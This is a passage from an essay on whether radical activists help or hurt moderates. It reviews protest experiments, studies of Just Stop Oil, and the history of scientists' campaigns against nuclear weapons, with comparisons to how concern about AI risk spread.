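| Radical agenda, moderate tactics | 4.28 | 5.12 | 55.01 | 70.19 |
| Radical agenda, radical tactics | 4.52 | 5.17 | 59.81 | 72.80 |

Radical tactics helped the moderates in both experiments. Averaged over the two agendas, support for the moderates in experiment 1 was 5.25 when the other group used radical tactics and 5.01 when it didn't. In experiment 2 the figures were 73.15 and 69.31, and radical tactics also made participants about four points more willing to go to the moderates' events or sign their petitions. Both differences in support are small, at about a seventh of a standard deviation (a measure of how much people's answers vary).

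The researchers concluded that radical flank effects come mainly from tactics rather than agendas. In experiment 1, a radical agenda made participants identify more with the moderates but didn't significantly change support for them. In experiment 2, it had no significant effect on anything the researchers measured about the moderates.

Participants did notice the radical agenda. In experiment 1, it reduced support for the radicals from 4.46 to 2.53, about twice the reduction that radical tactics caused. But participants gave the moderates little credit for not making the same extreme demand. Simpson and colleagues suspect that the public treats a group's actions as better evidence about it than its stated aims, because the actions have actually happened, whereas groups write their mission statements to look good.

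Still, the comparison between tactics and agendas was not quite fair, because participants saw a bigger difference between the tactics than between the agendas. In experiment 2, switching to radical tactics raised ratings of how radical the tactics were by 46 points. Switching to a radical agenda raised ratings of how radical the agenda was by only 26 points, partly because even the 15-year phase-out seemed fairly radical to many participants. Experiment 1 had a similar but smaller imbalance. A much more radical agenda might therefore have had more effect.

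The third row of the table, with extreme aims and peaceful methods, is the closest to the early AI subculture. In both experiments, support for the moderates was slightly higher in that row than in the first, but both differences are small enough to be due to chance. The experiments give some reason to doubt that a peaceful group with extreme demands makes moderate groups in the same movement look worse, at least to ordinary Americans. They don't show that radical agendas are useless to moderates.

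Simpson and colleagues think contrast explains why radical tactics increased support for the moderates. When the other group was violent, participants rated the moderates as less radical, identified with them more, and supported them more. But the researchers measured these perceptions without manipulating them, so participants may have identified with the moderates partly because they already supported them. Experiment 2 also provided weak evidence of assimilation, because the remaining effect of radical tactics on support was negative once the analysis controlled for how much support participants thought the moderates had from other people.

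The design may also have made the moderates look better by contrast. Participants read about the two groups within minutes of each other, and Simpson and colleagues acknowledge that with a longer gap, people might instead transfer their bad impression of the radicals to the moderates. No opponents claimed that the two groups were the same, and the moderates never commented on the radicals. Because no participants read only about the moderates, the experiments measured the effect of a neighbouring group being radical rather than moderate, not whether the moderates would have been better off without a neighbouring group.

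### Attempts to find the effect elsewhere

Dasch and colleagues designed their experiments without knowing what Simpson and colleagues had found, and got mixed results. In their British experiment, with 485 participants, the peaceful group gained half a standard deviation of support when the other group was violent (4.12 against 3.36 on a seven-point scale), more than three times the effect Simpson and colleagues found. In their American experiment, with 455 participants and a protest against fracking, the peaceful group's gain wasn't statistically significant. The contrast mainly reduced support for the violent group, which had less beside a peaceful group than beside another violent one.

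The American result is less of a contradiction than it seems. Support for the moderates rose from 3.56 to 3.83, about the same effect size as in the two experiments by Simpson and colleagues, but with about 150 people in each condition, the experiment could reliably detect only effects roughly twice as large. The British result is the outlier. Very few of the British participants were unsympathetic to the environmental cause, and in the American experiment only sympathisers supported the moderates significantly more when the other group was violent, so the British participants' sympathy might partly explain the result. The American article also described the two groups as having split from a single group over tactics, which may have made it harder to think of them separately.

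The British data are puzzling too. Participants rated the peaceful group as slightly more extreme when it appeared beside a violent one (2.32 against 2.08), the opposite of a contrast effect, yet they identified with it more and supported it more. Perhaps they were relieved to find a group in the story they could side with.

*Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement*, a preprint, reports a much larger, preregistered experiment on a representative sample of 8,001 French people. Participants were either in a control group or read about a peaceful march, an occupation of an office building, a blockade of public transport or damage to infrastructure. The more extreme the action, the more it reduced support for the group responsible, and there was no evidence that it increased support for a more moderate climate group. If participants were spread evenly over the five conditions,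 each had about 1,600 people, which should be enough to detect an effect of the size that Simpson and colleagues found. This is probably the best evidence against the claim that radical action generally increases support for moderate groups.

Some of the disagreement may come from differences in what the moderates say about the radicals. In *They're going too far*, a preprint about a preregistered experiment with 1,407 Austrian adults, the presence of a radical flank increased support for a moderate climate group, but only if the moderates distanced themselves from the radicals' actions instead of endorsing them. Participants saw moderates who did so as less radical and identified with them more. It would be useful to know how moderates fare when they stay silent, because Simpson and colleagues tested silent moderates and many real organisations choose to say nothing.

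Moderate groups can reject radical groups' tactics and still agree with them about the problem. Climate Matters' *Study of the month*, a University of Hamburg blog post, suggests that both groups may benefit from emphasising the messages they share. A moderate group could in principle do this and still condemn vandalism, though the Austrian experiment tested only the condemnation.

*Worth the Risk?* (Joly, Wagner and Carstens, 2025) reports another null result, from Germany. In June 2023, 1,698 people read a made-up news report about a climate protest near the transport ministry in Berlin. Depending on the version, the protesters stood in a park, blocked the road, or blocked the road and suffered violence from a driver. Average support for their actions was 8.0 out of 11 for the park, 5.9 for the blockade and 5.6 for the blockade with violence. None of the versions changed participants' support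 for the protesters' demands, their likelihood of voting for any major party, or their feelings about Fridays for Future, the moderate school-strike movement.

But this was a weak test of a flank effect. Participants' feelings about Last Generation, the group notorious for gluing itself to German roads, didn't change either. By 2023 most Germans had presumably made up their minds about these groups, and 23% of those who read about the protest in the park later wrongly recalled that the activists had blocked a street. Joly and colleagues also recruited their sample through social media and old email lists. It was 67% male and further left than the German population, although the effects were similar in most subgroups.

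### The moderates and the cause

Extreme protest can increase support for moderate groups while reducing support for their cause. *The activist's dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020) reports six experiments on movements including the animal rights, anti-abortion and anti-Trump movements. In all six, participants supported a movement less when it used extreme protest actions, such as blocking highways or vandalising property, and in five they also supported its central cause less. Two of the three researchers later worked on the experiments about radical flanks, which found no such damage to wider attitudes about animals or climate. In the French experiment, however, extreme protests reduced support for policies such as a carbon tax on fossil fuel companies.

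Two experiments from 2025 had the opposite result. Jarren Nylund and colleagues at the University of Queensland gave descriptions of climate protests to 178 Australian psychology students and a politically representative sample of 511 people in the UK. The protesters either held placards at a peaceful rally, or blockaded a property and spray-painted it. According to Anthropocene's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025), participants in both studies thought the extreme protesters more immoral than the peaceful ones, identified with them less and supported their group less. But in the British study, which asked more detailed questions, the extreme protests also made people more concerned about climate change and more inclined to act on it.

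Nylund suggested that people may separate climate activists from climate change more clearly than they do for other activists and causes, or that concern about the climate is now so widespread that a disliked protest can't reduce it much. Under either explanation, the result would be weaker evidence about a less familiar cause. It made no difference whether the target was a fossil fuel company's headquarters or a shop open to the public, which the researchers hadn't expected. The experiments also compared forms of protest, not pairs of groups, so they are better evidence about how protest affects the cause than about how it affects the cause's moderates.

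For AI risk, support for the cause matters at least as much as support for the moderates. An AI researcher could come to see Stuart Russell as reasonable and still think human extinction is a silly thing to worry about. In most experiments on radical flanks, the researcher's better opinion of Russell would count as a success for the movement.

### Just Stop Oil

Made-up groups have no history and no opponents who respond, so studies of real campaigns are a useful check. Just Stop Oil, a British group founded in 2022, wanted the government to stop licensing new fossil fuel projects. In November 2022 its members spent a week climbing gantries over the M25, the motorway around London, and stopping traffic. Social Change Lab, a research group that studies protest movements, knew the dates in advance and arranged for the pollster YouGov to survey a nationally representative sample just before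 and just after. Of the 1,741 people in the first survey, 1,415 also answered the second. The moderate group in the study was Friends of the Earth, a large, long-established environmental organisation.

The results later appeared in the journal article *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations* (Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues, 2024). The share of people who said they supported Friends of the Earth rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. The people whose awareness of Just Stop Oil had risen most also tended to have warmed most to Friends of the Earth. This is better evidence than a before-and-after comparison alone because it connects the change to Just Stop Oil.

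The link between awareness of Just Stop Oil and support for Friends of the Earth is still only a correlation. The UN climate conference COP27 ran from 6 to 18 November, a period that included the blockades and most of the second survey. People who followed the news more closely than usual that fortnight would have heard more about both Just Stop Oil and the climate, and the climate coverage might have warmed them to Friends of the Earth. Social Change Lab replies that if COP27 explained the pattern, people more aware of Just Stop Oil should also have been more supportive of climate policies, and they were not. That is reasonable, but it doesn't rule out every explanation of this kind. It also means that the moderates' apparent gain had no visible benefit for the policies they wanted. If anything, awareness of Just Stop Oil went with slightly lower support for those policies, though this could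 easily be chance.

The effect was also tiny. Average awareness of Just Stop Oil rose by 0.21 points on the survey's scale, and each extra point of awareness was associated with 0.09 points of extra support for Friends of the Earth. Multiplying the two gives about 0.02 points, roughly a third of the 0.06-point rise in average support. As Social Change Lab acknowledges, the survey may have contributed to this effect, because it asked about the two groups one after the other, which encouraged respondents to compare them. The study is also not fully independent of the earlier experiments, because Brent Simpson worked on both.

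Berglund, Davis and Finnerty (2026), in *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil's civil disobedience*, studied Just Stop Oil's whole three-year campaign using counts of British newspaper articles and several polls, including two of their own. The group received far more coverage than Greenpeace, Friends of the Earth or Extinction Rebellion. Most of this coverage was about disorder and crime, and the term "eco-zealots" appeared in 1,353 articles that mentioned the group. Most sampled articles from April 2022 quoted the activists, but by June 2023 the proportion had roughly halved.

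Just Stop Oil's campaign seemed to draw attention to oil and gas licences. Articles about licences rose from 106 in March 2023 to 1,304 in August, following a rise in coverage of the group. But they did not increase correspondingly in the months when the group was in the news most, because coverage had shifted to the group itself. In a small survey in July 2023, 83% of 250 people had heard of Just Stop Oil, but only 17 people could say roughly what it wanted.

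The public remained just as worried about climate change, though only 16% had a favourable view of Just Stop Oil. Opinion moved against a ban on new oil and gas licences in the summer of 2023 and later moved back. Berglund and colleagues attribute the shift to the Conservative government, because mainly Conservative voters changed their minds and most people didn't know that Just Stop Oil wanted a ban. They judged the campaign to have been "neither effective nor counterproductive" in its influence on opinion and party policy. They could not say what the parties would have done without Just Stop Oil, because they had no comparison case.

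Their paper also gives an example of a politician deliberately lumping moderates together with radicals, which the experiments left out. Grant Shapps, the energy secretary, called the Labour Party the "political wing of Just Stop Oil" when Labour opposed new licences. He did so even though Labour's leaders had distanced themselves from the group, which Keir Starmer and Rachel Reeves had both called "pathetic". It's hard to tell how many voters believed Shapps, but Labour won the July 2024 general election by a landslide, so the damage can't have been very great.

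### Armed flanks

Chenoweth and Schock made the largest comparison of real movements, analysing 106 mostly nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006. Each had a very ambitious aim, such as overthrowing a government or ending an occupation. Campaigns with an armed movement fighting beside them succeeded about as often as the others, once the analysis allowed for other differences. The armed movements may have done indirect harm, because fewer people joined the nonviolent campaigns they fought beside, and campaigns with fewer participants were less likely to win.

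An average effect of zero can hide large effects in both directions. Chenoweth and Schock studied four campaigns closely and thought that armed groups had done clear harm in two that failed, in Burma in 1988 and in South Africa between 1952 and 1961. In two successful campaigns, in the Philippines and in South Africa in the 1980s and early 1990s, armed groups both helped and hurt. Dasch and colleagues point out that causation may also run from low turnout to violence, because an unpopular campaign with few participants may drive its most desperate members to violence.

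There is also field evidence of harm from less extreme groups. Dasch and colleagues cite one study in which the Green Party received fewer votes near sites of environmental sabotage, and another in which an unexpected riot in Barcelona reduced support for the anti-austerity movement. These studies measured votes and support for a whole movement, whereas the experiments that found a benefit measured support for one named moderate group. This difference may partly explain why the results disagree.

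### Do scientists lose credibility when they campaign?

In all of this research, the moderates are campaigners, whereas in the AI case they were academics, whose influence depended on people trusting them as experts. If scientists lose that trust when they take sides, it would make sense for them to leave the campaigning to others.

John Kotcher and colleagues at George Mason University tested whether advocacy affects a scientist's credibility in an experiment published in 2017. They showed each of 1,235 Americans one of six statements by a fictional climate scientist. Some statements only gave information, such as a recent climate finding, while others called for action. The scientist's credibility was about equally high for five of the six statements, including one calling for limits on carbon dioxide from coal power plants. It was lower only when he called for more nuclear power plants.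 Trust in climate scientists as a whole didn't differ between the six statements.

So the public seems to tolerate quite a lot of advocacy by scientists, and what a scientist asks for may matter more than whether he asks for anything. But participants read a single statement by a scientist they had never heard of, so the experiment doesn't show how they would judge one who had campaigned for years or shared platforms with activists. It also didn't measure what other scientists thought.

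A survey of 71,922 people in 68 countries, published in January 2025 by Viktoria Cologna, Niels Mede and colleagues, gives a similar impression. Average trust in scientists was moderately high, at 3.62 on a scale from 1 to 5. About 52% thought that scientists should be more involved in making policy, and only 23% thought that they should not actively advocate for specific policies. The survey asked about scientists in general, so people who like the idea of scientists speaking up may change their minds when an AI researcher warns that AI could kill everyone.

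In *Civil disobedience by scientists helps press for urgent climate action*, Capstick, Thierry and colleagues go further and argue for scientists breaking the law. Their co-author Oscar Berglund also led the study of Just Stop Oil's whole campaign. They didn't test their argument with an experiment, and the studies of statements and opinions can't settle it. Disruptive tactics reliably make activists who aren't scientists less popular, and there is no obvious reason why scientists would be different.

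### Expert audiences, long periods and radical beliefs

Most of these participants were members of the general public, and none of the studies looked at experts judging a claim in their own field. Simpson and colleagues expect the public, more than committed activists, to judge a group by its actions rather than its words. Experts may give much more weight to a group's stated beliefs, because they can tell how unusual those beliefs are. An AI researcher in 2008 could have decided that a writer was an extremist just from reading their claim that a superintelligent machine would probably kill everyone. If experts do judge groups this way, the finding that tactics matter more than agendas could be correct for the public but not for the first audience the academics had to convince.

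The experiments and surveys also covered short periods. The experiments measured reactions within minutes, and the YouGov surveys were less than three weeks apart. By contrast, ideas about AI risk had well over a decade to spread before 2016, long enough for a claim to become familiar or for people to forget who first made it. Haines's accounts and the newspaper counts for Just Stop Oil cover several years, but neither can separate the radicals' influence from other causes.

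We also learn little from the experiments about groups that are radical only in their beliefs. In the work of Simpson and colleagues, a radical agenda was a demand, such as an end to meat-eating. The AI subculture did make demands, but outsiders mostly found it strange because of its predictions. A demand can be unpopular without seeming untrue, and an extreme demand doesn't make another group's milder one any more or less accurate. But a strange prediction can easily affect how people judge a similar one, since they may assume that both rest on the same bad reasoning. Research on how Bill McKibben's radical writing affected the climate debate is closer to the AI case, but it tracked the language of newspaper articles, not readers' beliefs.

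A suitable experiment would give AI researchers the same cautious article about AI risk by a well-known professor. Some would first read a much more alarming essay by a self-taught blogger, and the rest would read only the article. All of them would rate how plausible they found the professor's argument and how much they trusted him, both right after reading and a year later. The experiment would have been easy to run in 2005, when few AI researchers had heard of either kind of writer.

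## How did scientists and campaigners share the work against nuclear weapons?

The campaigns against nuclear weapons lasted for decades and involved many of the world's best-known physicists, so they provide evidence about long periods and expert audiences, which the experiments left out. They came in three main waves, in the late 1940s, around 1960 and in the early 1980s. The historian Lawrence Wittner, who wrote a three-volume history of the campaigns, thinks public opinion was the critical factor in governments' decisions to limit nuclear weapons, according to *Confronting the Bomb*, the Wilson Center's summary of one of his talks. Other historians and some former officials give the movement much less credit, and it is even harder to say which part of the movement deserves it.

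### The people who built the bomb

In July 1945, 70 scientists working on the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, signed a petition by the physicist Leo Szilard. They asked President Truman to offer Japan clear surrender terms before using the bomb. The petition never reached him, and the signatories couldn't appeal to anyone else because the project was secret.

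After Hiroshima, Manhattan Project scientists could speak in public, and people wanted to hear from them. Scientists at Los Alamos and other project sites formed associations, which soon joined as the Federation of American Scientists. A group in Chicago founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, which has carried the Doomsday Clock since 1947. Albert Einstein chaired the Emergency Committee of Atomic Scientists, which raised money and warned the public.

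The movement had one clear success. Scientists lobbied hard against a bill in Congress that would have given the military a large say in atomic research, and the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 put a civilian commission in charge instead. But the scientists cared most about international control of the bomb, which they failed to achieve. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime head of Los Alamos, helped write a government report that proposed handing the most dangerous materials and plants to an international authority. The United States put a revised version of the plan to the United Nations, and the Soviet Union rejected it.

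The people raising the alarm were themselves scientists, so the movement didn't need radicals to make it look moderate or academics to make it respectable. That was enough to win a domestic argument about how to run science, but not to make two hostile governments trust each other, which a better-organised movement probably couldn't have done either.

The scientists' warnings may also have backfired. The historian Paul Boyer argued that their campaign of fear helped prepare Americans to accept a nuclear build-up, because frightened people can easily conclude that their country needs more bombs. Wittner (2004), in *The Power of Protest*, draws a similar lesson and recommends that campaigners always offer a practical alternative when they warn of the danger.

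Scientists' credentials did not protect them for long either. In 1948 a congressional committee called the physicist Edward Condon one of the weakest links in atomic security. Oppenheimer's career as a government adviser ended in 1954, after he had recommended against developing the hydrogen bomb (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2024).

### Fallout and the second wave

In March 1954, fallout from an American hydrogen bomb test landed on a Japanese fishing boat. The whole crew fell ill and one man died. The British-based physicist Joseph Rotblat, who had left the Manhattan Project on moral grounds, then calculated that the United States was greatly understating the radioactivity from its tests. According to the Arms Control Association's *Physicists Built the Bomb, Urged Restraint Too*, press coverage of his findings added to public anger.

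Fallout gave scientists something to measure and gave everyone else a reason to worry about weapons that nobody was firing at them. By 1960 there were a number of groups doing quite different things about it:

| Group | Started | Main task | Main audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linus Pauling's appeal | 1957 | Showing that thousands of scientists opposed testing | The public and the United Nations |
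| Pugwash conferences | 1957 | Private talks between Eastern and Western scientists | Governments |
| St Louis baby tooth survey | 1958 | Measuring fallout in children's bodies | Parents and other scientists |
| National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE) | 1957 | Advertisements, rallies and lobbying | American voters and politicians |
| Committee for Non-Violent Action | 1957 | Trespassing at test sites and sailing into test zones | The American press and public |
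| Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament (CND) | 1958 | Marches and lawful campaigning | The British public and the Labour Party |
| Committee of 100 | 1960 | Mass sit-downs that broke the law | The British government and public |

Pauling, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist, launched his appeal for a test ban in May 1957, and 2,000 American scientists signed within two weeks. When he presented it to the United Nations the following January, it had more than 9,000 signatures from dozens of countries. It was hard to dismiss that many scientists as cranks, but they didn't settle the technical argument. The physicist Edward Teller, who championed the hydrogen bomb, replied that worldwide fallout was about as dangerous as being an ounce overweight. They disagreed partly because Teller was describing the risk to one person, which was tiny, while Pauling multiplied a tiny risk by the world's population and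 got a large number of deaths.

Pauling wrote books, appeared on television and testified in lawsuits over illness from fallout. Kvant (2024), a Danish physics magazine, contrasts this grassroots approach with that of other critical scientists, who hoped for more direct influence by getting closer to government.

The tooth survey is probably the clearest example of a division of labour in any of the three waves. Strontium-90, a radioactive product of nuclear explosions, is chemically similar to calcium, so children who drink contaminated milk store it in their bones and teeth. In St Louis, a committee of scientists and local residents asked parents to send in their children's milk teeth. Volunteers, most of them women, publicised the survey and sorted the teeth, and a laboratory measured the strontium. By 1970 the survey had collected around 300,000 teeth. The first results, published in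 *Science* in 1961, showed strontium levels rising in children born in the early 1950s.

The committee supplied figures but declined to campaign for a test ban. SANE and others could then use the figures in their own campaigns. This arrangement needed something measurable, and public enthusiasm that a laboratory alone could not have generated. It did not depend on a flank effect, since a parent could believe the measurements without having any opinion of the protesters.

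### SANE and its radicals

American pacifists planned two of these groups together at a meeting in Philadelphia in spring 1957. One, which became SANE, would be a respectable organisation for liberals who objected mainly to nuclear weapons. The other, which became the Committee for Non-Violent Action, would be for committed pacifists to take direct action. SANE introduced itself that November with a newspaper advertisement signed by 48 prominent Americans. A few months later, four pacifists tried to sail a small boat, the *Golden Rule*, into the American test zone in the Pacific, and the authorities arrested them in Hawaii.

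This arrangement is among the closest historical examples of a deliberate radical flank. Nobody seems to have measured whether the *Golden Rule* made Americans think better of SANE. The voyage brought the cause a lot of publicity, and SANE kept growing afterwards, but it had already been growing before the voyage.

SANE's worst trouble came from an accusation of communism, which had little to do with direct action. In May 1960, a Senate subcommittee under Thomas Dodd questioned Henry Abrams, an organiser of a large SANE rally soon to be held in New York. Abrams refused to say whether he was a communist, and SANE's co-chair, the magazine editor Norman Cousins, dismissed him. After Dodd claimed that communists had infiltrated SANE, its board barred them and made local chapters apply for new charters. By most accounts, SANE lost about half of its chapters in the New York area. Pauling withdrew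 his support. Dodd's subcommittee was also pursuing him for the names of people who had helped with his petition.

SANE's purge of communists was full dissociation, and it isn't clear that SANE gained much from it. Women Strike for Peace, founded in 1961, included women who were unhappy with the purge, and it refused to screen its members. When the House Un-American Activities Committee summoned some of them in December 1962, they brought babies and flowers, applauded each other's testimony and made the committee look ridiculous. Although only SANE had expelled its communists, Wittner reports that Jerome Wiesner, President Kennedy's science adviser, later gave both groups the main credit for the test ban treaty.

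### The British split

CND also clashed with its radicals, but over tactics. Its chairman, Canon John Collins, wanted to keep to lawful campaigning. Its president, the philosopher Bertrand Russell, resigned in 1960 and helped to form the Committee of 100, whose members promised to take part in mass civil disobedience. The two men quarrelled in public. In September 1961 a court jailed Russell, then 89, for a week, and a few days later police arrested more than 1,300 people around Trafalgar Square.

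In October 1960, just as the split became public, the Labour Party's conference voted for Britain to give up its nuclear weapons. It reversed the decision a year later. The Committee of 100 probably wasn't to blame, because the party's leader, Hugh Gaitskell, had spent that year organising against the policy, mostly in the trade unions, and would presumably have done so anyway. CND's Easter marches were still very large in 1961 and 1962, so the sit-downs hadn't frightened off its ordinary supporters. The damage was mostly internal, as the leaders used up time and goodwill arguing about each other.

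### Scientists in private

In 1955 Russell had also released a manifesto with Einstein and other eminent scientists, calling on scientists to meet and discuss the nuclear danger. Twenty-two met in July 1957 in Pugwash, a Canadian fishing village, and the meetings became regular. Kraft and Sachse (2020), in *The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs*, describe an elite, discreet organisation that admitted people by invitation only and tried to pass its ideas to governments through political contacts.

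Pugwash's leaders tried hard not to look like a communist front. They claimed political neutrality and were careful about using the word "peace", which many people in the West associated with Soviet propaganda. They also invited Western scientists from both left and right, including some with government connections. The physicist Eric Burhop, who had helped to organise the first conference, stepped back because he worried that his left-wing commitments would damage its reputation. Their critics remained largely unconvinced, and Dodd's subcommittee published a report on Pugwash in 1961.

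Government connections seem to have changed Pugwash. *Article Review Forum No. 852* (Evangelista, Clavarino and colleagues, 2019) collects reviews of new research on the conferences. In it, the historian John Krige argues that Pugwash began as a left-wing, dissident organisation and became politically orthodox. Wiesner attended, and Krige thinks nobody needed to tell him what to say, because he already shared US officials' views. By the 1960s, American and Soviet participants were treating nuclear deterrence as the starting point for discussion. Some of the Japanese scientists, who wanted to abolish nuclear weapons, thought this came close to betraying the Russell-Einstein manifesto.

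However, this more orthodox Pugwash had the most specific influence anyone has claimed for the organisation. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista, who studied its effect on Soviet policy, says the American participants worked hard to persuade their Soviet colleagues to limit defences against missiles. Such defences can be dangerous because a side that can stop most incoming missiles has less reason to fear retaliation, and the other side has a reason to build more missiles. In 1972 the two governments signed a treaty limiting these defences.

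Kraft, Nehring and Sachse (2018), in *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War*, call Evangelista's book the seminal work on Pugwash, but they also explain why Pugwash's influence on officials is hard to assess. The organisation worked through informal conversations whose secrecy made them useful to officials, and governments still keep many of the relevant records secret.

### Who deserves credit for the test ban?

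The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had stopped testing in 1958 and started again in 1961. Their negotiations were making no progress when the Cuban missile crisis frightened both sides in October 1962.

Wittner's *Looking Back* describes how Norman Cousins then became a go-between. Pope John XXIII had asked him to speak to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, about relations with the Vatican, and Kennedy asked him to add that the president sincerely wanted a test ban. Cousins met Khrushchev in December 1962 and again in April 1963, when Khrushchev was angry because he believed the Americans had gone back on an offer about inspections. After six hours, Khrushchev agreed to treat it as an honest misunderstanding. Cousins then suggested that Kennedy give a major speech on peace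 and wrote a draft, which Kennedy's speechwriter drew on for the president's address at American University in June. The negotiators reached agreement the following month. Cousins ran the public campaign for ratification, and the Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19.

Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, said the treaty was "achieved primarily by world opinion". His remark and Wiesner's are impressive testimony, because officials rarely like to admit that protesters influenced them. But both men had supported the treaty, and a politician might also rather say he followed the people than say he made a deal with Khrushchev. David Patterson, a historian who commented on Wittner's talk, thought most leaders were fairly pragmatic about nuclear weapons and the movement was only one of several important influences on them.

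A technical dispute also helped limit the treaty to a partial ban. Physics Today describes how American and Soviet scientists disagreed over whether monitoring stations could detect small underground explosions. They had the same data, but the Americans emphasised its limitations and the Soviets said it was good enough, each taking the position their government favoured. A shared scientific language did not produce the hoped-for agreement, at least when the experts were working for their governments. The treaty therefore left out underground tests.

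The treaty stopped the fallout but left the arms race alone, as one would expect if governments were responding to public fear. The same terms would also make sense if the only obstacle to a wider ban was detection. The United States carried out more nuclear tests after the treaty than before it, and SANE and CND lost supporters once the most frightening part of the problem had gone. This looks a lot like bargaining, with a concession that satisfied the moderates and quietened the movement. But the pressure came mainly from the size of the respectable opposition, and I know of no good evidence that the few people trespassing at test sites made Kennedy keener to deal with Cousins.

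### The Freeze

The third wave began in 1979, when several American peace groups were asking the United States to stop making nuclear weapons unilaterally. Randall Forsberg, a young arms control researcher, told them that most Americans would agree if they asked both superpowers to stop. Wittner points out in *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact* that pacifists and long-standing critics of the military led the resulting Freeze campaign, but designed it for the political mainstream and put its headquarters in St Louis instead of on the East Coast. The leaders chose this moderate campaign even though their own agenda was radical.

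The Freeze campaign was very effective at gathering support. Nearly a million people joined a rally in New York in June 1982. That autumn, ten states with about a third of the electorate held referendums on the Freeze, and voters in nine of them backed it. Support averaged 72% in polls in 1983.

Scientists and doctors gave the campaign technical backing. Feiveson and von Hippel (1983) argued against new weapons designed to destroy the other side's missiles, partly to help fellow physicists who wanted to join the debate. Physicians for Social Responsibility, which the paediatrician Helen Caldicott had helped revive, described what a single bomb would do to a particular city and explained that the surviving hospitals could not cope. Doctors had no special knowledge of nuclear strategy, but few people could dispute their authority on burns and radiation sickness.

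The White House took the freeze campaign seriously. In *A Force to be Reckoned With*, Maar quotes internal memos from 1982 in which President Reagan's staff discussed how to defeat the campaign or absorb it, for example by adopting the word "freeze". Reagan also said that foreign agents had helped to start it, although the FBI found no evidence that the Soviet Union was directing it. Maar thinks the campaign eventually lost momentum because politicians won votes with the idea and then watered it down, and because Reagan offered a defensive shield against missiles as a rival hope in 1983. Reagan was easily re-elected in 1984, and the American and Soviet governments never negotiated a freeze.

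### Nuclear winter and Carl Sagan

In 1983 five American scientists, including the astronomer and television presenter Carl Sagan, calculated that smoke from burning cities could block enough sunlight to cause months of freezing temperatures, even in summer. Sagan announced this "nuclear winter" in *Parade*, a Sunday newspaper magazine with millions of readers, and at a Washington conference, about eight weeks before their paper appeared in *Science*. Many scientists had reviewed the work at a closed meeting that spring, but most of Sagan's colleagues heard the conclusion before they could check the calculation.

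The model was also very simple, with no oceans, winds or seasons. In 1986 Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider used a more realistic one and found much milder cooling, though still enough to threaten harvests. Critics accused Sagan of putting politics before science. His reputation suffered further in 1991, when he warned that smoke from burning Kuwaiti oil wells might disrupt the climate across much of Asia and it didn't. Since 2007, studies with modern climate models have again found that a large nuclear war would cause severe and lasting cooling, so Sagan may have been closer to the truth than his reputation at the time suggested.

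In the experiment on climate scientists' advocacy, the public tolerated most of it. Sagan's case suggests that other scientists can be less tolerant, particularly when a colleague goes to the press first. His publicity brought the idea of nuclear winter to people who would never have read *Science*. But the Defense Department accepted that nuclear winter was possible and concluded that this strengthened the case for its existing policies.

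### Did the movement change policy in the 1980s?

Officials have explained the "zero option" differently. In November 1981 Reagan proposed that both sides give up their medium-range missiles in Europe. History News Network reports that Richard Burt, a State Department official, told the activist Mary Kaldor that the idea had come from her movement's banners. Stan Riveles, a retired arms control negotiator, described the proposal as a ploy. He said the administration expected the Soviets to refuse and wanted their refusal to persuade the public to accept the new American missiles.

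The Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev eventually accepted the offer. Reagan's secretary of state, George Shultz, recalled that withdrawing it by then would have been "political dynamite", and the two sides signed a treaty in 1987. So Riveles could be right about the motive and Wittner about the result. The protesters had made the position familiar enough for a hostile government to adopt, and the government then found it hard to abandon.

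Gorbachev's own reasons matter at least as much. In *Unarmed Forces*, Evangelista argues that Pugwash and International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War influenced Soviet policy. The physicians' group was well placed to do so because its Soviet co-founder, Yevgeny Chazov, was a heart specialist who treated the country's leaders. Evangelista thinks the centralised Soviet system made this kind of influence unusually effective. Outsiders found it hard to reach the leader, but few people could stop him once they had persuaded him. American activists could easily reach members of Congress but had to persuade a great many of them.

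Many observers still think these groups had negligible influence and that Reagan deserves the credit for ending the Cold War. Some of Reagan's biographers add that he had always hated nuclear weapons, in which case he may not have needed protesters to change his mind. Even New Politics' *An Intellectual Activist*, a sympathetic review of Wittner's work, says he sometimes overstates the movement's successes. Wittner has very strong evidence that officials worried about protest, but his evidence that protest changed what they did is weaker. The same events that alarmed the public, such as hydrogen bomb tests and the collapse of détente, also gave governments their own reasons to negotiate.

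### Lessons for other technical dangers

Some of this should apply to other dangers that only specialists fully understand. Campaigners can make people want an answer while scientists do the measuring, and it helps if the scientists keep some distance from the campaign. Private talks can continue during public protest, though the participants may adopt the assumptions of the governments they hope to persuade. Purges and public quarrels clearly do harm, and the nuclear groups that went through them gained little.

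But the bomb had already destroyed two cities, so its critics never had to convince anyone that it was real, and the argument was about what to do next. The critics also included Einstein, Niels Bohr and many of the people who had built the weapon, whereas AI's most celebrated scientists mostly raised the alarm long after outsiders had. We can therefore learn a fair amount from the nuclear cases about turning credibility into policy, but much less about how a strange claim becomes credible.

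The years before the bomb are a closer match. In 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the most eminent nuclear physicist of the time, dismissed getting useful power from atoms as "moonshine", and Szilard began thinking about how a chain reaction might prove him wrong. In 1939 Szilard asked Einstein to sign a letter warning President Roosevelt that Germany might build a bomb. Einstein hadn't worked on chain reactions, but Roosevelt would recognise his name.

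## What happened in environmentalism, AIDS activism and nanotechnology?

Szilard was a physicist, so Einstein could follow his argument before putting his name to it. Other campaigners started with much weaker credentials. Bill McKibben, who led the campaign for universities to sell their fossil fuel shares, is a writer. Mark Harrington, who helped change how American researchers test AIDS drugs, had studied German art and film. Eric Drexler, who popularised the word "nanotechnology", published his best-known book five years before he had a doctorate.

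McKibben's ideas reached the business press in a milder form, and Harrington and his fellow AIDS activists won seats on government research committees. A large American research programme took Drexler's word "nanotechnology" for its name but made little use of his ideas.

### Fossil fuel divestment

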